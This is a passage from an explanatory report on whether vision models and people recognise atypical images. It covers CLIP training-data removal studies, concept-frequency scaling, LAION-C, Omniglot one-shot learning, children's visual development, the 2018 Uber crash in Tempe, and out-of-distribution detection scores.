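Removing the close matches from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. A standard ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy as the retrained CLIP model would score only about 14% on them, so the retrained model kept around 30 of CLIP's roughly 36 points of effective robustness. CLIP's success on the sketches evidently didn't come only from memorising pictures that closely resembled them.

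This is weaker evidence for general recognition than it seems, because the procedure removed a sketch only if it was very close to one of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that CLIP might combine what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. To test whether a model can recognise drawings without ever having seen one, researchers would have to remove every drawing from its training data.

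### Removing every drawing

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 pictures from the LAION collection by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural pictures kept the fine texture of real surfaces, while renditions were mostly sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. The team used most of these labels to train classifiers, which then sorted the whole collection. At a strict setting, the classifiers identified 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions, and left out the doubtful ones.

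At least 7.9% of LAION consisted of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. After the look-alikes were removed in the earlier experiment, 6.4% of the remaining pictures, more than 11 million, were still renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million pictures each. They also used their classifiers to clean the test sets, because some pictures in sets such as ImageNet-R were photographs.

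| Training set of 57 million pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not affect accuracy on natural pictures. The comparison with the second row is the most informative because that model had the same kind of natural pictures as the first, only fewer, whereas a random sample of LAION differs from the natural pictures in many ways. The ratio between the first and last rows was also about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so there was no sign that more photographs would eventually make drawings unnecessary.

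Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation and that the older problem is unsolved. The evidence on drawings supports them. The 17.8% may even be too high, because the classifier was 98% precise on a sample of LAION, and a 2% error rate would leave over a million pictures of other kinds among the 57 million.

The results of the two experiments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. CLIP can recognise a sketch without having seen a close match in training, but it needs to have seen other sketches. It doesn't seem to need a great many. The model trained on the random sample, which contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions, did nearly as well as the one trained on the set with 23%, though ambiguous pictures such as collages may have helped.

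Training on photographs also helped the models recognize drawings. Models trained on more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions in their training sets to reach the same accuracy. Smith and colleagues' detector for children's drawings showed the same pattern.

The question is still open for unusual photographs. The model trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as other CLIP models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in odd positions. Drawings in the training data therefore don't explain why CLIP does better on an overturned chair. But the 57 million natural pictures surely include some overturned chairs, which nobody removed. Removing them would be hard, because a classifier can learn to detect a drawing more easily than an "unusual position", which means something different for every object.

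### The price of rare things

The removal experiments compare having many pictures of a kind with having almost none. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied the amounts in between. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of objects, from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in five training collections. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it.

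They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP, average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training examples of the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds the same number of points, b. To gain d points, developers have to multiply the number of examples by 10^(d/b). The table shows an invented case in which b is 10 points and accuracy starts at 30%.

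| Examples of the concept | Accuracy | Extra examples for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

If b is 20 points, each 10-point gain in accuracy would take about 3.2 times as many examples. The line must end at 100% accuracy, but accuracy on a rare concept is far below that.

Developers who just collect more of the web have to collect more of everything to get more examples of one rare thing. If one picture in a million shows a certain bird, a collection of 400 million pictures has 400 examples of it, and reaching the next step in the table, 4,000 examples, takes 4 billion pictures. Switching to a different source wouldn't help much either, because concepts that were rare in one of the five collections tended to be rare in the others, even though the collections differed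 greatly in size and in how they were filtered. Udandarao and colleagues compared four of them and found correlations from 0.63 to 0.97. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections.

The researchers checked whether training pictures that resembled the test pictures could explain the trend. When they removed the 50 million most similar pictures from LAION, accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of the number of training pictures showing a concept. Accuracy also rose this way in models trained on 30 million generated pictures with a different mix of concepts.

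Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 rarest concepts, including the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, and found that 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on them than on ImageNet. This result does not show that rarity alone causes the low accuracy, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. A worm snake looks much like other small brown snakes, so the models would probably still make some of their errors even if it were common. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would need to train models on different numbers of pictures of the same snake.

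Larger models did relatively well on the rare concepts. They gained about 1.6 points on this test for each point they gained on ImageNet, so the gap was closing. But model size barely helped with the unusual anatomy in AdversarialAnatomyBench, possibly because a rare concept such as a worm snake has its own name and appearance, while a six-fingered hand looks almost exactly like a five-fingered one, which is much more common and has a different correct answer.

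Captions also limit how much additional data can help. Udandarao and colleagues found no concept shared by the picture and its caption in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection. People rarely write down how many fingers a hand has, so even a collection with thousands of six-fingered hands may contain few examples that train a model to output "six".

### Distortions that are rare on the web

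Another way to test for general recognition is to make pictures that are unlikely to be on the web. ImageNet-C no longer serves this purpose, because its distortions, such as noise, blur and compression errors, are common in online photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six stranger distortions for *LAION-C* and applied them, at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet pictures from 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures. Others redraw it in short vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways as in a faulty video signal, change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, or cover it with geometric shapes or with stickers cut from other photographs.

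The LAION-C paper reports several checks that its distortions were unfamiliar. The most direct one measured how much the image features of each dataset as a whole differed from those of LAION, with larger numbers meaning a greater difference. LAION-C scored about 70 and ImageNet-C about 40.

Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories. Each student worked with two of the distortions, so the average for each distortion comes from about six people. In the table, the middle column covers mosaics, vertical lines and shifted strips, and the last column covers brightness changes, shapes and stickers.

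| | All six distortions | Picture rebuilt or shifted | Brightness changed or parts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large image classifier | 67.5% | 57.7% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 51.1% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 22.5% | 17.2% |
| Best student for each distortion | 55.2% | 64.0% | 46.5% |
| Average student | 47.0% | 55.1% | 38.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions, which was far from true a few years earlier. This large improvement since ResNet-50 is the best evidence that some models can handle kinds of pictures they were not trained on.

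But most of the lead over people comes from the last column. Stickers covered about two thirds of the object at the lowest strength and over 90% at the highest. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used what was left of the background, which gives little information about the object itself. The best classifiers had also trained on pictures with parts hidden, which may have prepared them for stickers and shapes. When the distortion broke up the whole picture, EVA-G was only slightly better than the average student and worse than the best ones. Models and people also made different mistakes. Their error consistency was never much above 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement.

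More data does not fully explain the progress, either. A medium-sized model trained only on a large version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, while another medium-sized model, first trained on 2 billion LAION pictures, scored 36.4%. The comparison is rough because the second model divided its pictures into coarser patches, but the extra pictures did not guarantee an advantage.

Training on the distortions used in the test helped much more. Li and colleagues trained a large model further on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and fell by less than a percentage point on undistorted pictures. They did this to show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object, but the results also show how well more data works once developers know which kind of picture is missing.

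### What this means for newer models

The removal experiments used small CLIP models and a public training set. Outsiders can't repeat them with the leading models of 2026 because their developers don't publish the training data. Without that data, outsiders also can't tell why GPT-5.4 has a large lead over ResNet-152 on ObjectNet. GPT-5.4 could be better at recognizing objects in odd positions, or it could have trained on more pictures of such objects, or on the ObjectNet photographs themselves, which have been online since 2019.

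Other tests from 2026 suggest that, even with more training pictures, better performance on typical pictures doesn't reliably carry over to atypical ones. On ImageNet-V2, a model's accuracy on the original pictures almost determined its accuracy on the new ones, but in CounterCount the model that did best on ordinary pictures was well behind another on altered ones. A developer who improves a model's score on ordinary hands therefore can't count on a matching improvement for hands with six fingers.

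Deliberately adding the missing pictures is more promising, but the gains vary. The generated pictures that Qi and colleagues added helped their tracker much more with prosthetic elbows than with absent joints. Developers also need to know what is missing. They can add pictures of prosthetic arms or six-fingered hands once someone has reported the failure, but not pictures of unusual inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

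## How people recognise things after few examples

People seem to cope with atypical images without having seen many like them. Someone who has seen few or no six-fingered hands can count the fingers on one, and a child can tell that a stick figure is a person. A six-fingered hand is still a hand, with one more of a familiar part, and a stick figure shows a familiar category in a new kind of picture. Neither case quite fits few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from one or a handful of examples. In both cases people draw on everything they have seen before, so the claim that they need few examples depends on what counts as an example.

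### A boy who grew up almost without pictures

*Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962) describes a boy whose parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. They tried to keep pictures away from him and never named one in his hearing, but he still often passed a Japanese print on a wall and billboards beside the highway, and six times he came across a picture book or the label on a jar of baby food.

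By 19 months he was looking for pictures himself. He glimpsed a horse on a television in the next room and cried "dog", and pointed to the babies on a high-chair sticker and said "baby". His parents could not have ignored such remarks for much longer, so the researchers began the test.

The researchers handed the boy 21 cards with drawings or photographs of things such as cars, shoes, dolls and keys. With one exception, he saw the outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he couldn't learn from the photograph what the drawing meant. Two judges who had not been in the room then listened to tapes of his answers. They knew his pronunciation from hearing him name the real objects, and they had a list of eight possible words, but they did not know the order of the cards. They matched his answers to the line drawings better than chance (p < 0.01). Some answers remained doubtful,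 because what sounded like "shoe" may have been the boy saying "thank you" for the card.

The boy had learned from solid objects and could name drawings, though nobody had taught him what a drawing was. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on photographs alone, so it had not learned from drawings either, but it did badly on them. The boy's and the model's scores are not comparable, since the model had to choose among far more categories and the boy saw only things he knew well. Hochberg and Brooks suggest that people respond to lines on paper as they have learned to respond to the edges of real surfaces. If so, an outline drawing is a less unusual input for a person than for a model trained on photographs.

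Hochberg and Brooks studied a single child, who had already seen some pictures and many patterned surfaces, and had spent 19 months seeing solid objects. They claim only that at least one child can recognise drawings without instruction. An outline drawing also preserves the width of an arm, which a stick figure leaves out.

In *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, however, Deregowski (1972) concluded from experiments in Africa that people have to learn some of what they need to perceive pictures. The two views may concern different skills. Hochberg and Brooks note that the one earlier study on the question, also from Africa, was about judging depth in a picture, which is harder than naming a pictured object such as a shoe.

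### Characters learned from one example

To compare people and machines on new categories, researchers need things that neither has seen. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. Its dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with both images and recordings of the pen strokes.

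In the main test, participants saw one image of a new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The 40 participants had an error rate of 4.5%, and could probably have done better, since they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. The error rate was 13.5% for a convolutional network and 38.8% for a method that compared the shapes of the images directly.

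The researchers' own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), had an error rate of 3.3%. It represents a character as a plan for drawing it in strokes, each running from the moment the pen touches the paper until it lifts. The program builds each stroke from a library of common smaller movements, with brief pauses between them. The plan also specifies where each stroke begins, for example at the end of an earlier stroke or somewhere along it.

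The program combines the plan with a model of how people's handwriting varies. For M images of the same character,

P(ψ, θ₁ … θ_M, I₁ … I_M) = P(ψ) · Π P(θₘ | ψ) · P(Iₘ | θₘ)

where ψ is the plan, θₘ is one particular drawing made from it, and Iₘ is the resulting image. The first factor is high for plans that resemble ordinary handwriting. The second allows for shaky movements and differences in size or position, and the third describes how ink appears on the page.

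Given one image I₁, the program searches for plans that could have produced it. It then adjusts these plans to fit each of the 20 candidates, and chooses the candidate I₂ with the highest log P(I₂ | I₁). If the new character is a circle with one tail, a candidate with a longer tail scores high, because writers often vary the length of a stroke. A candidate with two tails scores low even if most of its ink is in the same place as the original's, because the plan has no second tail.

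A similar plan for a hand might be a palm with a finger attached five times. A sixth finger would then be a small but obvious change to the plan. Nobody has shown that people represent hands like this, but the example illustrates how someone could notice an extra finger without having seen one before.

Lake and colleagues also tested their program with parts of it removed. When it had to draw every character as a single stroke, errors rose to 14.0%. When it could not use what it had learned from other alphabets about how handwriting varies, errors rose to 11.0%. So the program needed both the ability to divide characters into several strokes and its earlier training on 964 characters from 30 alphabets.

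BPL had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from recordings of pen strokes, while the networks had only images. Its designers also built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. Its success shows that this structure is enough for learning from one example, but not that people use the same structure. Photographs are not produced by an equally simple process that the program could infer.

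### What later systems needed

In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed other researchers' systems for the task. Many used meta-learning, in which a network practises on thousands of small one-example problems instead of learning a fixed list of characters. Reported error rates had fallen to a few percent, but most researchers had made the task easier. They tested networks on telling apart characters from different alphabets, which look less alike, and they quadrupled the number of training characters by counting copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters.

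Lake and colleagues therefore retrained one of the best methods, prototypical networks, on the original task. The figures below are error rates for choosing among 20 characters from one alphabet.

| | 30 training alphabets | 5 training alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
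| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

The last system in the table compares two images repeatedly, looking at different places each time. It made fewer errors than people, but it was also trained on stretched and shifted versions of the characters. Networks can therefore reach human accuracy on this task if developers supply enough variety. When trained on only five alphabets, which is closer to what a person knows, the prototypical network made about seven times as many errors as BPL.

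*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still lists BPL as having the previous best result on the hardest version of the task without extra training images. None of these systems is a modern VLM, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Classification was one of five tasks that came with Omniglot. According to Lake and colleagues, the other four had received less attention, and no new system had attempted all five. A person who has seen one new character can also copy it, split it into strokes and invent others in the same style, and BPL could do all of this. Judges trying to distinguish BPL's new drawings of a character from people's were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

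### Shape in the first years of life

Children also learn names from few examples. In 1988, Landau, Smith and Jones described how young children extend the name of a new object to other objects of the same shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. This bias is about how children apply new words, whereas the cue-conflict score tests networks on categories they were trained on.

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) reports that by the age of two, children begin to recognise objects by overall shape instead of local features, and to apply names they know to new objects of similar shape. One study suggests that the change in recognition comes first. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022) explain that others have argued that words come first, because learning a label such as "dog" draws a child's attention to the shape that dogs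 share.

Their own experiments with infants of 6 to 12 months suggest that this ability starts early. The infants relied on an object's skeleton, the lines that run along the middle of its parts, roughly where the bones would be in an arm or leg. Some infants of that age already look towards an object when a parent names it, but they know few words, so language is unlikely to be the main source of the ability.

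A skeleton describes how parts connect, ignoring their surface and most of their width. A stick figure is close to a drawing of a person's skeleton in this sense. If people represent shapes this way from infancy, a stick figure preserves most of what they use. This remains an inference, though, because the infants did not look at stick figures.

### Children and networks on degraded pictures

Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults on pictures of 16 familiar kinds of things. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons. In one experiment the researchers turned up to 35% of the pixels black or white, and in another they scrambled the image to different degrees.

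Children aged 4 to 6 were more accurate on the distorted pictures than two networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. The children made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, mostly because of particular categories such as clocks, of which they recognised only 36%, compared with 97% for adults. But distortion lowered children's and adults' accuracy by about the same proportion.

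The networks with much larger training sets did as well as people, and sometimes better. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion pictures, was right on 64.2% of the moderately and heavily distorted images, compared with 65.9% for teenagers of 13 to 15. Despite the similar accuracy, the networks relied less on shape, which decided at most 57% of any network's answers to the cue-conflict images and between 88% and 97% of people's, depending on age. Children and adults also tended to fail on the same distorted images, with an error consistency of about 0.36 between age groups, compared with 0.13 between networks and people.

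The selection of pictures favoured people, because Huber and colleagues used only images that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. They did this to avoid frustrating the children. Each experiment also had only three adults, so the adult scores are rough.

In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) gave 128 children aged 3 to 5 a harder task. Each child saw an outline of an object for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with other patterns shown before and after it, and chose which of two objects it was. Some children saw complete outlines, some saw distorted ones, and some saw outlines with pieces missing.

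The four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition, even at 100 milliseconds. The three-year-olds did better than chance at all speeds with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with distorted outlines and only at 250 with broken outlines. A child who can recognise a distorted outline in 200 milliseconds should also be able to recognise it in 250, so this pattern probably reflects the small number of children in each group.

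The researchers compared the children with several networks. For each network, they trained six kinds of final classifier on up to 300 photographs of each object and kept the best result. The networks matched the three-year-olds at the fastest speeds or on the hardest outlines, but rarely matched the older children.

The full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), found that some models could match children, but only with more examples of objects than a child could possibly see. Ayzenberg concluded that human vision is "far more data efficient than current AI" (Temple University, 2025). That conclusion depends on an estimate of how much children see.

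### How much a five-year-old has seen

Huber and colleagues based their estimate on fixations, the short pauses between eye movements in which people take in most visual information. The children in their youngest group had an average age of 5.1 years. By then, according to the researchers, a child has been awake for 99.4 million seconds and makes 2.56 fixations per second:

99.4 million × 2.56 ≈ 254 million fixations

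Successive fixations often land on nearly the same scene, so the researchers also calculated lower figures. Counting a new image about every second gives 85 million, and about every eight seconds gives 11 million. Their lowest estimate, 4.2 million, assumes one image per minute. They seem to have divided the number of fixations by 60, when dividing the number of seconds by 60 would have given 1.7 million. Their figure for waking time, more than 14 hours a day, is also suspiciously high, but neither problem matters much when the estimates vary this widely.

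The size of a training set also depends on whether repeats count, because a network usually sees each picture many times. Huber and colleagues suggest comparing the low estimates for children with the number of different pictures, and the high estimates with the total including repeats.

| | Different images | Images including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Child of five | 2–11 million | 85–254 million |
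| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 115 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

SWSL and SWAG clearly needed far more data than a child. ResNeXt had about as much as a child if repeats count, but was less robust. How much more data BiT-M needed than a child depends heavily on how one counts. It coped with distortion about as well as a child of six or seven, who by the same estimates has seen around 14 million different images and made some 320 million fixations. On those counts, BiT-M needed hardly more data than the child. If one instead counts one new image per second, the child has seen only about 110 million, and BiT-M needed four times as many.

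The counts also leave out qualitative differences between a child's experience and a model's training data. BiT-M had a label for every picture, while a child hears a name for only a tiny share of what it sees. But a child sees objects move, chooses where to look, and can pick things up. Head-camera research cited by Huber and colleagues found that toddlers see few different objects of each kind but see those few very often. A collection of web photographs instead contains a great many different cups, for example, with usually one view of each.

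A five-year-old has seen between one and eight million images of hands, assuming one new image every one to eight seconds and a hand in one image out of ten. The imaginary training set has only 100,000. Most of the child's images show the hands of the same few people, but from all sides and while opening, closing and holding things.

Participants in the "one-shot" character task also had relevant experience, because they had spent years reading and writing, even if they had never seen the alphabet in the test. They already knew what characters are like, so they only had to learn from the one example how this character differs from others.

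### Training networks on what infants see

A more direct comparison is to train a network on video of what a child sees. Researchers put a lightweight camera in an infant's hat or on a headband and record everyday life at home. For *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, a study of how infants learn the names of objects, parents used a 22-gram camera to record about six hours over two weeks, wherever they liked while the infant was awake. *SAYCam* is a larger collection of recordings that follows infants over a longer period.

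Networks trained on this kind of video have had mixed results. Huber and colleagues cite one study where the networks learned useful high-level features and another where the networks' activations predicted activity in the visual parts of the brain. A third study, from 2021, estimated that the methods of the time would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match people at recognising objects. This extrapolation can't be precise, but even a large error would leave a wide gap between the networks and people.

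The order of the examples also seems to matter. According to Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, the scene in front of infants changes slowly at first and faster as they grow older. Networks trained on video in this order later became better at recognising objects. Developers usually shuffle all the pictures in training, which removes any such benefit.

However, head cameras miss much of what an infant experiences. Six hours of video covers about half of one waking day, or a seven-hundredth of the infant's waking time in the first year. The hat cameras recorded what was in front of the infant's head, but not where the infant looked or what it touched. If a network learns poorly from such video, the cause may be the network's structure or the missing experience.

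### Pictures that people cannot read

People are much less reliable on some unusual pictures. In *SEVA*, fewer than one in five guesses about hurried sketches named the right object. People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds did about as badly as image classifiers. Medical students were also less accurate on unusual anatomy than on ordinary anatomy.

To make a two-tone image, researchers turn a photograph into patches of pure black and white, which removes many edges and adds false ones where shadows fall. Yoon, Winawer and colleagues (2007) report that adults often can't tell what such an image shows. After a brief look at the original photograph, they recognise it immediately, and the effect lasts. The photograph gives them a prior, which in this case helps them see what the image shows.

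Preschool children generally could not recognise the two-tone image even with the photograph beside it. Yoon (2011) found that simple instructions did not help, but children improved when the researchers convinced them that the two-tone image was the same physical object as the photograph, only transformed. Adults from the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people with little exposure to modern pictures, had similar difficulty. Yoon suggests that the skill may come from growing up in a culture full of pictures.

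*Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* reports that four- and five-year-olds asked to find a hat in a two-tone image often pointed to a hat-like outline in the wrong place. They were matching local outlines and missing how the patches formed a whole. Burgert and colleagues found a similar reliance on local shape in convolutional networks.

The ability to perceive other aspects of overall shape also takes years to develop. Nayar (2015), in *From local to global processing*, tested children aged 3 to 10 on illusory contours, which are edges that people see but that aren't drawn, and found that children reached adult levels only at 7 or 8. This is consistent with the work on skeletons in infancy, because an infant can use the overall shape of a clearly visible object long before it can assemble a shape from fragments.

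### Structure, experience, parts or a second look

One explanation for people's success is that the brain has useful structure before it sees anything. The boy who named drawings is evidence for this, and so is infants' use of skeletons. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* describes brain scans of 130 two-month-olds who were looking at pictures from 12 categories. The researchers could predict the category from the brain activity, as Henry reports in *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*. As with a probe on a network, though, the information they found may play no part in what the baby does. A two-month-old has also been awake for some 700 hours, so experience could have shaped these categories. Ayzenberg and Behrmann's review, *Development of visual object recognition*, attributes infants' rapid progress to both biology and early experience.

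Experience matters. *Recovery from Early Blindness* describes a man who gained his sight as an adult and could not recognise people by their faces. His drawings of a bus improved over the following year as he learned to use what he saw. His brain may have changed during the years of blindness, so we can't tell from his case what a newborn's brain lacks. The tests with outlines also suggest that experience matters, since networks did better on them after training on more varied pictures.

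The kind of experience people have with hands is a better candidate than the amount for explaining why they see a sixth finger. Someone who has seen millions of five-fingered hands and hardly any others should very strongly expect five, so the amount cannot be the explanation. People use their fingers separately, feel them and count on them, which gives them reasons to keep track of each one that don't apply to a model trained to describe photographs. Huber and colleagues cite a network that learned from simulated touch as well as vision and became less sensitive to changes in viewpoint, though this did not test counting.

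Representing objects as parts most directly explains how people notice a sixth finger, because an extra part changes the description even when nearly all of the picture stays the same. It would also explain why models trained to point at each object did best on Vo and colleagues' five-legged animals. The experimental evidence that people represent objects this way is indirect. BPL performed much worse without its strokes, but that result is about a program and about characters, which people do draw in strokes.

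People can also look at an image more than once before answering. In Vo and colleagues' study, participants had two seconds to count an animal's legs, enough for about seven fixations at the adult rate, so they could recheck a leg they were unsure of. In the tests with outlines, networks with recurrent connections, which process an image repeatedly, generally did better than those without. None of these studies showed people a six-fingered hand for only a tenth of a second, so it is unclear how often they would answer "five" without a second look.

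Looking again is a weaker explanation for recognising drawings, because four-year-olds could identify some broken outlines in 100 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes. Researchers disagree about how much feedback within the brain could contribute at such speeds. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that it begins after about 80 milliseconds, while *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* treats processing as still mainly one-way at 200 milliseconds. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) asked whether people and networks start out alike and diverge only once feedback and memory affect people's answers. They concluded that the differences appear early.

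## Can a system notice that an input is atypical?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. A system that detected when an input was unlike its training data could slow the car and check again, much as a human driver can when unsure what is ahead.

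### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and the object's previously tracked positions.

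Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
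| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, and a record of her positions would have shown this. But each time the software changed her label, it was left with a single position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" a little longer, it predicted that the object would follow its lane.

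The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the street, only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Someone pushing a bicycle at night may have been rare in the training data, but the designers had left out these common crossings.

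The software could label an object "other" when it couldn't identify it. But it treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The frequent label changes were another sign that it couldn't identify the object, but each time the label changed, the software deleted the past positions that would have helped most.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the maximum braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash. In that situation, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

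The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down from six seconds until one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The Board also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against the complacency of people who monitor automation. It cited two further factors, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

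Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo's braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. In the company's own simulation, a version from September 2018 identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

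Robotaxis in 2026 run on different systems, and some evidence suggests that these systems now account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its software detected the child as soon as she emerged from behind another vehicle and cut the speed to under 6 mph. If so, the car had too little time to stop, which is a different failure from the one in Tempe.

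UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document why they are safe, and monitor them after release. Monitoring is probably the most useful requirement for atypical inputs, because testers can stage only the situations they have thought of.

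### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means giving each input a score for how unlike the training images it is, and flagging those beyond some threshold. The simplest score comes from the classifier's own probabilities. For each label k, a classifier computes a raw score z_k and converts it into a probability:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

A program can flag every image whose most likely label has a probability below, say, 70%. This catches many images that fall between two labels, such as a half-closed hand when the classifier's only labels are "open hand" and "fist".

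Image recognition models often fail to detect that a picture is unlike anything in their training data. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 100% over a fixed list of labels, even when none of the labels fits the image. Training also sets the boundary between labels without determining how far the familiar images extend on either side of it.

Suppose the classifier relies on one feature x, the apparent length of the fingers, which runs from −2 for a tight fist to 2 for an open hand, and the raw score for "open hand" exceeds the one for "fist" by 2x. The classifier then assigns a fully open hand a 98.2% probability of being "open hand". A garden rake with very long tines might have an x of 10, and the classifier would assign it a probability within a few billionths of 100%. The rake is further from the boundary between the two classes than any real hand, so the classifier is more confident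 about it.

The energy score uses the raw scores before the conversion removes their overall size:

E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(z_k / T)

The constant T is usually 1. Say an open hand has raw scores of 10 and 6, and a cup has raw scores of 4 and 0. The difference is 4 in both cases, so the highest probability is 98.2% for each. But the energy is −10.02 for the hand and −4.02 for the cup. High energy means that no label fits the picture strongly, so a threshold between the two values would flag the cup.

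Energy would still miss the rake, because raw scores of 18 and −2 give it an energy of −18, lower than the hand's. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that familiar pictures have low energy, because the cross-entropy loss stays the same if all the raw scores rise or fall by the same amount. Developers can add a training term that separates the energies of familiar and unusual pictures, but they need examples of unusual pictures to do so.

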